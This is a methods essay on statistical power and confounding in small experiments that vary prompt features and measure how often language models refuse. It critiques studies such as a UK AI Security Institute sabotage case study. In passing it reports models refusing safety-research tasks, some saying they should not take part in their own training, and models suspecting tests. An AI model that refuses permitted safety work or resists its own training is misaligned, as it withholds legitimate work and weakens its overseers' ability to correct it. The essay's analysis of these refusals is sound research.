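# Statistical power and confounding in small prompt-factor experiments on language-model refusal

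## Prompt-factor experiments on refusal and what can go wrong in a small one

In a prompt-factor experiment on refusal, a researcher changes chosen features of the prompt given to a language model and compares how often the model refuses each version. For example, the researcher might change a task's stated purpose, or who it affects, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the model refuses one version more often, the changed feature may be the cause. But many of these experiments collect only about ten replies per version, so the difference may be due to chance. Another feature that changed at the same time may also have caused the difference, and this problem can occur in an experiment of any size.

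### Refusals and their causes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance by how much of the requested work they contain. They disregard what the model says it will do, since it may open with a refusal and then answer, or promise help and give none. The classification prompt in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) has a different middle category, indirect refusal, in which the model offers an alternative instead of an answer. A simple experiment can define a refusal as a reply that does not deliver the requested work, whatever its tone, but it needs a separate rule for partial answers. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of replies.

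A model's refusal often includes a reason. Li and colleagues distinguish claims of inability, appeals to the provider's rules and objections to the requested act, and some refusals give no reason. But a stated reason is generated text and may not match what caused the refusal. Changing the prompt and measuring how the refusal rate changes is a more direct way to look for causes.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports on 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts without them. The paper describes the two groups as equivalent in meaning. However, the two rates average to the overall 12.2% only if about one conversation in twenty contained such words, so the comparison seems to divide the whole collection by vocabulary. If so, the prompts with attack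 words may also have differed from the others in the difficulty or subject of the task. An experimenter can remove that doubt by changing only the word in a given request.

### Why the same prompt gets different replies

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw near the start of a reply can lead the model to refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

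Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". The models were small by current standards (7 to 12 billion parameters), and some of the variation in labels came from the model that assigned them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, also found inconsistent refusals in six larger commercial models. After redrawing about 4,500 refusals four times each, the study found between 9 and 144 prompts per model that were refused on some draws and not on others.

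Replies to the same prompt disagree mostly when the request is borderline. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed. By that standard, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. This complicates experiments, because borderline requests leave the most room for a prompt feature to change the outcome but also have the noisiest replies.

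Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts changed label across seeds. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of this kind of variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding gives slightly different sums. Some providers have also withdrawn the temperature setting. According to documentation from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature value. A user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message from a model that accepted only the default value of 1.

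Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, even where this works, because it changes the behaviour being studied. In the simplest case, where the model chooses between refusing and answering with a single token, a prompt refused 60% of the time at ordinary temperature is always refused at temperature zero, and one refused 40% of the time is never refused. Raising the temperature also changes behaviour. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven open models refused at temperature zero and found that only 91.9% of the replies were still refusals at a temperature of 2.0. It is therefore better to treat each prompt as having a probability of refusal at a given temperature, and to estimate that probability from a sample of replies.

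### A running example

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write training examples for a language model and varies three features of the prompt. The purpose of the training is either safety (making a model less inclined to resist shutdown) or general (making it better at mathematics). The model to be trained is either the one writing the examples or another one. The model writing the examples works either alone or with a user who answers its questions. This example is invented, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a real study with four factors much like these.

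Each of the three features is a *factor*, and the values it takes are its *levels*. Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations. A *cell* is one combination and the replies collected under it. A design that runs every combination is a *full factorial*. Here each cell has ten replies, for a total of 80.

| Cell | Purpose | Affected model | Autonomy | Refusals out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
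| A | Safety | Itself | Alone | 7 |
| B | Safety | Itself | With a user | 5 |
| C | Safety | Another | Alone | 6 |
| D | Safety | Another | With a user | 4 |
| E | General | Itself | Alone | 3 |
| F | General | Itself | With a user | 2 |
| G | General | Another | Alone | 2 |
| H | General | Another | With a user | 1 |

An *item* is the underlying request, here the request for training examples, which appears in eight versions. A *replicate* is one of several replies to exactly the same prompt. The simplest form of the experiment has one item, and the ten replies in each cell are replicates. The researcher could instead write ten different items and collect one reply to each in every cell. Replies to the same item tend to resemble one another, which is called *clustering*, so the researcher usually learns less about requests in general from another reply to an old item than from a reply to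 a new one.

The *main effect* of a factor is the change in refusal rate between its two levels, averaged over the other factors. The four safety cells contain 22 refusals in 40 replies (55%) and the four general cells contain 8 in 40 (20%), so the main effect of purpose is 35 percentage points. The same arithmetic gives 15 points for autonomy and 10 for the affected model.

An *interaction* is the amount by which one factor's effect differs between the levels of another. When the model works alone, a safety purpose raises the refusal rate from 25% to 65%, or 40 points. With a user present, it raises the rate from 15% to 45%, or 30 points. The interaction between purpose and autonomy is therefore 10 points. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports a larger interaction, between the task and how strictly the prompt demanded an answer. When judging offensiveness, models tended to refuse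 more if the prompt left them free not to answer, but strictness made almost no difference when they judged whether one sentence follows from another.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity an experiment aims to estimate, including the requests and models it is averaged over. An example is "the difference in refusal rate between safety and general purposes, for this request, on this model, averaged equally over the other two factors". "The effect of purpose on refusal" is too vague to be an estimand. Jordan's study shows how much the choice of estimand can matter. It tests whether a model complies more readily with a request after first refusing a larger one, and its main estimand is the average change in compliance over 60 items, for one model at a time. Compliance rose by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 and fell by 23 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An average over all nine models would be about 5 points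 and would hide both results.

### A gap that chance can produce

Cells A and B differ only in autonomy. The model refused seven times out of ten when it worked alone and five times out of ten with a user, a gap of 20 percentage points. This gap is not enough to conclude that working alone makes the model more likely to refuse.

If autonomy made no difference and the true refusal rate were 60% in both cells, two batches of ten replies would still differ by two or more refusals about half the time. This figure, about 0.5, is a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. It is not the probability that autonomy has no effect. Tests that make slightly different assumptions give somewhat different values. Researchers often call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and this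 one is far above it.

A *confidence interval* is more informative, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. The usual approximation, which Miller recommends for model evaluations with many questions, is crude for cells of ten, but it gives a fair idea of the scale. It puts the interval for A against B at about −22 to +62 points, so working alone might reduce refusals considerably, increase them greatly or have no effect.

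For the same reason, the researcher cannot conclude that autonomy has no effect. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true rates were 70% and 50%, a difference most people would consider large, an experiment comparing ten replies from each condition would reach significance only about 5% to 13% of the time, depending on the test.

More replies would narrow the interval. If the rates stayed at 70% and 50%, it would run from about 7 to 33 points with 100 replies in each cell, and from about 16 to 24 with 1,000. Pooling cells also helps. The main effect of purpose compares 40 replies with 40, and its interval runs from about 15 to 55 points, so even this small table contains fairly good evidence that purpose matters for this request.

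### A gap with more than one possible cause

Cells A and H are much further apart, with seven refusals and one. If their true refusal rates were equal, a gap that large would occur in only about one in a hundred experiments. Chance is a poor explanation, but the researcher still does not know what caused the gap, because the prompts differ in three ways. The prompt in A has a safety purpose, affects the model itself and leaves the model to work alone, and the prompt in H does none of these.

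This is *confounding*, in which two or more variables change together, so their effects cannot be told apart. Suppose the researcher had run only these two prompts, with 1,000 replies to each, and again found rates of 70% and 10%. The interval for the difference would be narrow, from about 57 to 63 points, but it would describe only the combined effect of all three changes. Collecting more replies averages out noise, which varies from one reply to the next, but it does not separate the three effects, because the prompts still differ in all three ways.

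The other six cells make it possible to divide the 60 points among the three factors. About 35 points are attributed to purpose, 15 to autonomy and 10 to the affected model, though estimates from 80 replies are uncertain. A researcher who drops cells to save money can lose the ability to separate these effects. With only A, C, F and H, every safety prompt has the model working alone and every general prompt has a user. The refusal rate is 65% for safety prompts and 15% for general ones, and the 50-point gap is the sum of the effects of purpose and autonomy. Confounding caused by the choice of cells is called *aliasing*.

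An *unanalysed factor* is one that varied in the experiment but has no term in the analysis. If the researcher runs all eight cells but compares only the safety and general purposes, autonomy is unanalysed. It is still balanced, because half the replies for each purpose come from a model working alone. In the four-cell version, a researcher who left autonomy out of the analysis would attribute the whole 50-point difference to purpose.

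Some confounding variables are not among an experiment's listed factors. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports more refusals when a statement of legal authority is placed before a request. Because the length or formality of the added text might have been responsible, the researchers also tested paraphrases with the same length and style. On Llama, the lawyer version produced 11 refusals out of 200 with one wording and 12 with the other. On Apertus, the paraphrase raised the count from 34 to 57. The researchers concluded that the claim of authority drives the effect. The paraphrases are good evidence that the result is not a fluke of one wording, but they cannot rule out an effect of length or style because they keep both the same. Testing for that would require added text that is equally long and formal but claims no authority.

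### The decisions, in order

An experimenter has seven decisions to make, preferably before collecting any data that will count toward the results, because the early decisions limit what the later ones can achieve.

1. State the estimand: which difference, for which requests, on which models and at which settings.
2. Write the levels of each factor so that a change of level changes one thing, and check the versions for differences in length, tone and content.
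3. Choose the cells. Running fewer than the full factorial is legitimate if the experimenter knows which effects will then be aliased.
4. Choose the items, and decide how to split the replies between new items and replicates of old ones.
5. Decide the smallest difference worth detecting, and collect enough replies to have a good chance of detecting it.
6. Fix the rule for scoring a reply as a refusal, including partial answers, and decide who or what will apply it.
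7. Write down the main comparison, the factors that will have terms in the analysis and the reason for leaving out any others, then report the counts for every cell.

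## How prompt variables get mixed up with one another

The confounding between cells A and H is easy to see in the running example's table, but confounding in real experiments is often harder to notice. One edit may change several things at once, or some combinations may be missing. A simulated user may behave differently across conditions, and a phrase may lead the model to infer things that the experimenter never wrote. The software may also send prompts differently in different conditions. Several of these problems occur in a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The study describes its design in enough detail for readers to find them.

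### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. To simulate the work they adapted Petri, a tool in which a second model, the evaluator, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the evaluator throughout. It worked from written scenarios that combined four factors:

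- *Research motivation* is the behaviour that the research aims to change. Safety-relevant motivations included making a model less protective of its own survival and less likely to blow the whistle without good reason. General ones included better mathematics and fewer errors in using software tools.
- *Research activity* is the method, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor for a model's traffic.
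- *Replacement threat* is present when the research is on the tested model itself and absent when it is on another model.
- *Autonomy* is whether the tested model works alone or helps a user.

The main results cover five groups of scenarios.

| Scenario group | Motivation | Research is on | Evaluator told to seek misalignment | Also run autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Research | Safety-relevant | The tested model | Yes | Yes |
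| Safety Research, No Threat | Safety-relevant | Another model | Yes | Yes |
| General Research | General | The tested model | Yes | No |
| General Research, No Pressure | General | The tested model | No | No |
| General Research, No Pressure, No Threat | General | Another model | No | No |

The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused often, and refused safety-relevant work much more than general work. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less. The researchers concluded that research motivation generally drives refusals, and that removing the replacement threat does not change the overall refusal rate.

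The design tests the replacement threat cleanly twice, because the two safety groups differ only in this factor and so do the two No Pressure groups. However, the researchers point out that a model could also see work on another model as a threat, if that other model might replace it. In that case the "No Threat" scenarios still contained some threat, and the comparison would understate its effect. Neither the text nor the captions give the number of conversations in each group or a confidence interval for the difference, so a reader cannot tell whether "no difference" rules out a gap of 20 points or only a much larger one.

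The reasons the models gave make this harder to interpret. When the research was on the tested model itself, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, saying that they should not take part in their own training. If the threat left the overall refusal rate unchanged, these models would presumably have refused the same tasks anyway and given another reason.

Safety Research and General Research are the closest comparison for motivation because they share the same threat and the same instructions to the evaluator. In the general scenarios, however, those instructions sometimes led the evaluator to make harmless tasks objectionable. The researchers created the No Pressure groups to correct this, but they ran no safety scenarios without pressure. Safety Research therefore differs from General Research, No Pressure in both motivation and the evaluator's instructions.

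The conclusion about motivation probably still holds. Removing the pressure slightly raised refusals for the pre-release Opus 4.5 and lowered them for Sonnet 4.5, while both models refused safety-relevant work much more often than general work. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because the researchers designed the safety topics to provoke unusual behaviour, drawing on earlier conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Opus 4.5. The average refusal rate over these topics may be well above the rate for ordinary safety research. The choice of topics may also explain part of the difference between those two models and the other two.

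The researchers were mainly looking for sabotage, not refusals, and found no confirmed case. An automated judge flagged a few conversations, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. Scenarios that press a model hard make sense in a search for sabotage, but a study designed to explain refusals would have needed more of the missing combinations of prompt variables.

### Combinations that nobody ran

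The last column of the table also shows that the researchers never ran the general scenarios autonomously, although they ran the safety scenarios both with and without a user. If all the conversations were pooled, the autonomous set would contain only safety scenarios, while the interactive set would contain both kinds. The autonomous set would then have more refusals even if autonomy had no effect. The institute avoids this mistake by plotting the groups separately.

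In the running example, suppose the researcher never runs cells E and G, in which the model works alone for a general purpose. The remaining autonomous cells, A and C, contain 13 refusals in 20 replies (65%). The four cells with a user contain 12 in 40 (30%), so the gap is 35 points. In the safety cells alone, the rate with a user is 45%, and the gap is only 20 points. The other 15 points are an error caused by the general prompts, which lower the average only for the cells with a user.

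Restricting the comparison to the safety cells removes this bias, but the result is then the effect of autonomy for safety purposes only. The experiment provides no information about the effect for general purposes, and no statistical adjustment can estimate it without assuming that autonomy has the same effect for both. In the full running example, the two effects differ by 10 points.

### Edits that change more than one thing

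Even when an experimenter runs every combination of factors, variables can get mixed up if changing one factor's level alters several things. In the institute's study, for example, the autonomous model had a different system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), an extra tool for reporting that it had finished, and no user to talk to. If it stopped work without using the tool, the evaluator sent a standard notification asking it to continue.

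The procedure after a refusal differed too. Petri allows the evaluator to return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach. In the autonomous setting, the researchers told the evaluator to go back only after sending at least five notifications. Some models that had first avoided the task began to comply after two or three. Repeated requests therefore lowered refusals in one condition, which could have hidden an increase caused by working alone. The researchers saw no clear pattern for autonomy in the refusal rates, but those rates reflect the combined effect of autonomy and the other differences between the conditions.

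The No Pressure change also combined two edits. The researchers deleted a line that told the evaluator to make the tested model sabotage the task, and they replaced the descriptions of misaligned behaviour in each research activity with a statement that the task was benign. Refusals changed slightly afterwards, but the results do not show which edit was responsible.

A package of differences can be the right thing to study. A company deciding whether to let a model work unattended may want to know the effect of its actual autonomous setup, including the system prompt and the notifications. The estimand should then be the effect of the whole package. To find out whether the absence of a user matters in itself, the experimenter needs intermediate versions, such as one with the autonomous system prompt and a user still present. Each version adds a cell, so it takes less work to remove unnecessary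 differences between the levels before the experiment begins.

### A simulated user who adapts

In a single-message experiment, the researcher can read every prompt and check what differs between conditions. When another model, the evaluator, plays the user, the scenario is only an instruction to the evaluator, which writes the messages the tested model sees. Those messages may differ more between conditions than the researcher intended.

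The researchers at the institute noticed this in a task about improving mathematical performance. The evaluator changed it into a task about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving pedagogical advice, and the tested models sometimes refused. Such a conversation counts as a refusal of general research, although the model refused a different request from the one in the scenario. The same instruction probably had less effect in the safety scenarios, where the request was already contentious.

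The evaluator also reacts to what the tested model does. It may explain more to a hesitant model, or return to an earlier point and rephrase after a refusal. A factor that makes the model hesitate early on will therefore also change the later messages, and the final refusal rate will reflect both the factor and those changes. This matters less if the experimenter scores only the first reply, because the evaluator has not had a chance to react yet. The institute reports several refusal measures because one scenario can contain several attempts.

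Using a fixed script for the user's messages removes most of this confounding, because every tested model in a condition receives the same messages and the scripts for two conditions can differ only in the factor. But a script cannot answer an unexpected question, and a user who ignores questions may look unrealistic. An experimenter who needs an adaptive user can give the evaluator model that plays the user the same instructions in every condition, forbid it to change the task, and read a sample of its messages without knowing which condition they came from. If the experimenter can guess the condition from something other than the factor, that other feature is confounded with the factor.

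### What the model infers from a phrase

Suppose the researcher in the running example uses one fixed prompt and changes only the words that state the purpose. This also changes the situation that the prompt suggests. Compared with a request about mathematics, a request to make a model less inclined to resist shutdown is more likely to come from a safety team and more likely to be a test. Language models learn such associations from text, and their replies can depend on details that the prompt leaves open.

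Survey experiments on people have the same problem, which Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) formally defined in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Let *Z* be the version of the text a person reads (0 or 1), and let *B* be that person's belief about a background feature of the situation. The two versions are *information equivalent* if *B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0) for every person and every relevant background feature. If they are not, a difference in responses may come from the background beliefs instead of the factor being tested.

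To test this, the researchers gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons and varied whether the country was a democracy. They then asked about ten background features of the country ten years earlier. People who read about a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. The two groups differed significantly on all ten features, although the basic story mentioned none of them. The researchers call these questions placebo tests because the factor should not affect the answers.

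Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same effect in a language model. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the price of 40 products across 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised a product's price and asked the model to fill in missing details, it also gave higher prices for the last visit and for competing products. In an actual experiment, changing the product's price would have affected neither. The model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell as prices increased, whereas purchases by about 1,000 people in a matching survey fell steadily.

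Gui and Toubia explain this by showing that the same prompt can be read as two different questions. The first is what the shopper does when somebody sets the price, *P*(*Y* | do(*D*)), where *Y* is the purchase and *D* the price. The second is what the shopper does when the price happens to be at that level, *P*(*Y* | *D*). The answers differ because in ordinary life a high price often means an expensive shop or a period of inflation. A better model cannot solve this, because one prompt cannot give the right answer to both questions.

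Unlike experiments in which a model stands in for a person, a refusal experiment studies the model itself, so comparing two prompts correctly measures the effect of the words. If the estimand is the effect of a user adding a sentence about safety, everything the model infers from that sentence is part of the effect. Those inferences become a confounder when the researcher wants to claim that the user's purpose itself matters, with the rest of the situation unchanged. Many studies measure the effect of the words and then draw a conclusion about the purpose.

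The institute's study contains some evidence of such inference. The tested models mentioned the possibility of a test more often in safety-relevant scenarios than in general ones. Overall, without its reasoning mode, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 12.7%. The replacement threat also made the pre-release Opus 4.5 more suspicious. A model that suspects a test or a manipulation attempt may refuse for that reason, so part of the effect of motivation could come from suspicion.

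### Spelling the assumptions out

One remedy is to state the details that the model would otherwise infer. The researcher could write in every cell's prompt that the user works at a university and that nobody will deploy the trained model. If the model accepts these statements, the purpose can no longer affect what it assumes about the user's workplace or the trained model's deployment.

The experiments with people and models partly support this remedy. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength, the two groups' beliefs about these and closely related features became more alike, though rarely identical. Beliefs about region, religion and wealth still differed. Telling people to treat the story as general rather than about a specific country had little effect. Gui and Toubia got more realistic purchases when they described the simulated shopper's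 age, income and similar characteristics, but the problem did not disappear.

Added details can also change the behaviour under study. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost the same or less. Real shoppers pay less attention to such comparisons. In another test, they gradually increased the number of characteristics describing each shopper from 14 to 30, and the model's predictions improved at first, then got worse. The likely reason is that mentioning a detail gives it more influence on the reply. In a refusal experiment, a sentence saying that nobody will deploy the trained model may raise or lower refusals by drawing attention to deployment.

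Gui and Toubia prefer to explain the experiment in the prompt, so they wrote that the price was random and gave its range. Across several GPT models, the new prompt reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%. However, it also cast the model as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, while the old one had cast it as the customer. This is another bundled edit, so the improvement may come partly from the new role. The method is also a poor fit for refusal experiments, because a model may respond differently to a request described as part of an experiment than to one presented as real.

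Dafoe and colleagues had the most success with an alternative that put the randomness inside the story. They described a fragile democracy whose president was shot. In one version he died and the army took over, and in the other he survived and democracy continued. Because the outcome depended on where a bullet landed, readers could infer little from it about the country's religion or wealth, and most of the differences in background beliefs shrank. In the running example, the prompt could explain that a scheduler picks a model at random for each training run, and then state whether it picked the model writing the examples or another one. It is harder to invent a random assignment like this for the purpose variable.

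People can draw inferences even from a random event. In a related experiment, the researchers told people that a company awarded childcare places by lottery. Winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the company, perhaps because winners assumed it offered more places. Adding a scheduler also changes the story, so the result may not apply to requests without one.

An experiment without information equivalence can still give the right answer. In the nuclear weapons study, people were less willing to attack a democracy in all versions of the story, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the version with the shooting. A reasonable compromise for a small refusal experiment is to state the one or two details most likely to matter, word them identically in every cell, and run a placebo test in separate conversations. For the placebo test, the researcher can ask the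 model who probably wrote each prompt and whether it is a test, then compare the answers across levels of the factor. Different answers are a warning of confounding, but similar answers are weaker evidence against it, because the assumptions a model reports may not be the ones that affected its reply.

### Two findings on stated purpose

Two experiments on the purpose stated in a prompt seem to contradict each other. Mentioning research led to more refusals in one, while denying that the work was research led to more refusals in the other.

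The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a test in which four models had the harmless task of rewriting 100 harmful queries as safe paraphrases of the same length and technical level. Each model received every query, with its context, three times. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave partial or degraded answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

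In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied a more contentious request. A user asked for software that would give another model impossible tasks to see how distressed its messages became. The researchers kept the request and changed one sentence. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined, or if it removed the harmful core of the experiment and said so. The table shows the percentage of refusals.

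| Sentence added to the request | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The work might inform future research | 15 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The work is not for research and the user is just curious | 51 | 55 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The increases for Claude and Kimi are too large to dismiss as noise. Each condition had 25 replies and used four paraphrases of the request. Even if each percentage for Claude came from only 25 independent replies, the 95% interval for its increase from 17% to 51% would run from roughly 10 to 58 percentage points.

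In the third version, the user denies a research purpose and also says they are "just curious", which makes the cause less certain. The original request already mentioned curiosity, but the added sentence makes it the only motive. A version in which the user denied research and named another practical purpose, such as testing a product, would help separate the effects of these two changes.

The first two rows show why comparisons with the prompt that states no purpose need care. Cassel and colleagues observe that Claude tends to infer a research purpose when the user gives none. If so, "might inform future research" added little to what Claude would have inferred anyway, while "not for research" removed an assumption that had made the request more acceptable.

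In the rewriting task, the phrase may have had the opposite role. It may have made the harmful queries look like material for attacks on a model, whereas the request alone could pass for ordinary editing or content moderation. This is only a guess, because the reported comparison is between one phrase and no phrase. A control phrase of similar length, such as "for a linguistics course", would show whether the mention of AI safety mattered or whether any stated purpose would have had the same effect.

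The two experiments also used different models and different definitions of refusal, and "AI safety research" is more specific than "research", so their results can both be correct. Another test by Cassel and colleagues supports this. They asked models to build a similar evaluation of emotional instability, with the user giving no motive, an AI safety motive or an AI welfare motive. Claude never refused, so a safety purpose does not raise its refusals in general. But the share of replies in which it added some protection for the model under test rose from 51% with no motive to 59% with the safety motive and 98% with the welfare motive.

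Souly and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 refused to help them alter transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. It agreed after a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. Each result comes from a single conversation, so Sonnet 4.5 might have agreed on a second attempt without any explanation.

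To settle the disagreement, a researcher would have to give the same models both tasks with the same set of sentences about purpose. One sentence should cite AI safety research, one another kind of research, and one a purpose unrelated to research. A fourth should deny that the request is for research, and a control prompt should include no such sentence. If the effect of each sentence depended on the task, the apparent contradiction would be an interaction between purpose and request.

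### Prompts found in the wild

In the experiments above, the researchers wrote the prompts, so they could in principle have removed the confounding. Researchers cannot do this with prompts from ordinary use, where wording, task and difficulty vary together.

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study of a cybersecurity competition, has this problem. Besides attack vocabulary, it examines statements of authorisation, such as a user's claim to be on the defending team. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a statement and 11.6% of those without. The researchers conclude that stating authorisation makes refusal more likely, perhaps because attackers make the same claims. But the competing students may have been more likely to mention their role when a request was risky or when a model had already refused them. Either tendency would raise the refusal rate for prompts with these statements, even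 if the statements themselves had no effect.

The labels create further overlap between vocabulary and task. The researchers assigned both by searching for keywords, and "exploit" appears in both lists, so a prompt containing it is labelled as having attack vocabulary and can also be categorised as vulnerability assessment. This overlap matters because refusal rates differed greatly between tasks, from 0% for log analysis to 43.8% for strengthening a system's defences.

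Combining features also produces very small groups. The highest refusal rate the researchers emphasise is 50.0%, for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, compared with 28.7% for prompts with attack vocabulary alone. Judging by the published percentages, only about ten of the 2,390 prompts had both features, so the 50% is probably five refusals out of ten. Comparing these two rates is no more precise than comparing two cells of the running example.

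The researchers tried to isolate authorisation by rewriting refused prompts without it. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the raw comparison because the underlying request stays nearly the same. However, the published example, a request for a password-guessing tool, changes other words too. A competition try-out "to train our cyber athletes" becomes a cybersecurity challenge "to enhance our skills", and the informal "creds" becomes "credentials".

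Testing a rewording on prompts that a model has just refused also confounds the new wording with a new draw. The model would answer some of these prompts on a second attempt even if they were unchanged, as Jordan found after redrawing refusals. Resending the original prompts alongside the rewritten ones and comparing the two sets of new replies addresses this problem. Rewriting prompts that the model answered the first time would also be useful, since the change might cause some refusals as well.

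With enough data, researchers can compare prompts within the same task category or adjust for several features in a regression, but both methods only account for features they have measured. The competition data suggest that much remains unmeasured. A program trained to predict refusals from attack vocabulary and authorisation alone ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole text did so 83% of the time.

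*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prompts written for the purpose. Its 141 biology prompts form 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task framing stays the same and the biological risk is either benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends). A difference in refusals within a set therefore cannot come from one branch of biology having riskier requests than another. Prompts collected from real users show how often those users meet refusals, while matched prompts are better for finding out why. A researcher can get some of both advantages by writing a matched version of each real prompt.

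### Conditions of the run

The experimenter's software can also introduce a variable. The most serious case is when it sends successive test prompts in the same conversation. Each reply then depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including any previous refusals, which establish a pattern of refusing.

In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta sent 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or meaningless prompts to four models under two system prompts. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a run of refusals on the ambiguous prompts, and Gupta first reported this as a property of the model. In a revised analysis, Gupta gave every prompt its own session, repeated the experiment three times, and found that the run of refusals was an artefact of asking the prompts one after another in the same conversation.

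If a researcher sends all the safety prompts first and the general ones afterwards in one conversation, purpose and position change together. Randomising the order would separate the two, but earlier replies would still influence later ones. Using a new session for every reply removes both problems, provided the service has no memory feature that carries information between sessions.

The server batching that Thinking Machines described is a much smaller concern. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar) measured how often it affects refusals. Changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety labels, but a check of 63 candidate cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to 0.16%. At that rate, an experiment with 80 replies would have about a one in eight chance of containing a changed reply.

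Kadadekar also retested 55 cases whose label had seemed to change. Standard software reproduced the change in 22 of them. With a setting that makes the calculations independent of batch size, none changed, which is strong evidence that batching was the cause. A separate test varied which requests shared a batch and found no overall effect on refusals, though it could not have detected an effect smaller than about 4.7 points.

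Batch effects of this size add a little noise, and they confound the comparison only if the batches differ between conditions. The same applies to larger changes over time, such as an update to the model or a switch to another provider. A researcher who runs one cell on Monday and another on Friday cannot separate the factor from anything else that changed during the week. Excluding replies that reach a time limit can have a similar effect, because if a factor makes the model work longer, more replies are removed from one level than from the other. Cassel and colleagues stopped most replies after 30 minutes but allowed 60 in one condition for Kimi K3, and they excluded the few that reached the limit.

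The precaution takes almost no effort. The software can put all 80 requests of the running example in random order, send each in a new session, and record the time, the exact model version and any failed or excluded reply.

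## Choosing which combinations of factors to run

After writing the levels of each factor, the experimenter decides which combinations to run and how to divide the replies among them. The running example has eight possible combinations and a limit of 80 replies. The table compares four ways to allocate those replies.

| Design | Cells | Replies behind each effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
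| One factor at a time | 4 cells of 20 replies | 20 against 20 | Each effect applies to one setting of the other factors |
| Full factorial | 8 cells of 10 replies | 40 against 40 | Each single cell is small |
| Half fraction | 4 cells of 20 replies | 40 against 40 | Each main effect shares its estimate with an interaction |
| Matched versions | 40 requests in 2 versions | 40 against 40 | Only one factor varies |

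### One factor at a time, or every combination

To vary one factor at a time, the researcher picks a baseline prompt and changes a single feature in each of the other cells. With H as the baseline (general purpose, another model, with a user), D changes only the purpose, F only the affected model and G only autonomy. At the running example's refusal rates, the three effects are 30, 10 and 10 percentage points, while the full factorial gives 35, 10 and 15. Both sets are correct. The first measures the effect of each change to the baseline prompt, and the second averages the effect of each change over all settings of the other factors.

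The full factorial estimates the effects more precisely from the same 80 replies. All 80 count towards each of the three main effects (purpose, affected model and degree of autonomy), so each estimate compares 40 replies with 40. Varying one factor at a time compares only 20 with 20. With refusal rates around 40%, the 95% interval extends about 21 points either side of the estimate for the full factorial and about 30 points for the one-at-a-time design. The one-at-a-time design would need 160 replies to match the full factorial's precision. Its three comparisons also share H as their baseline, so if H happens to produce too few refusals, all three effects look too large.

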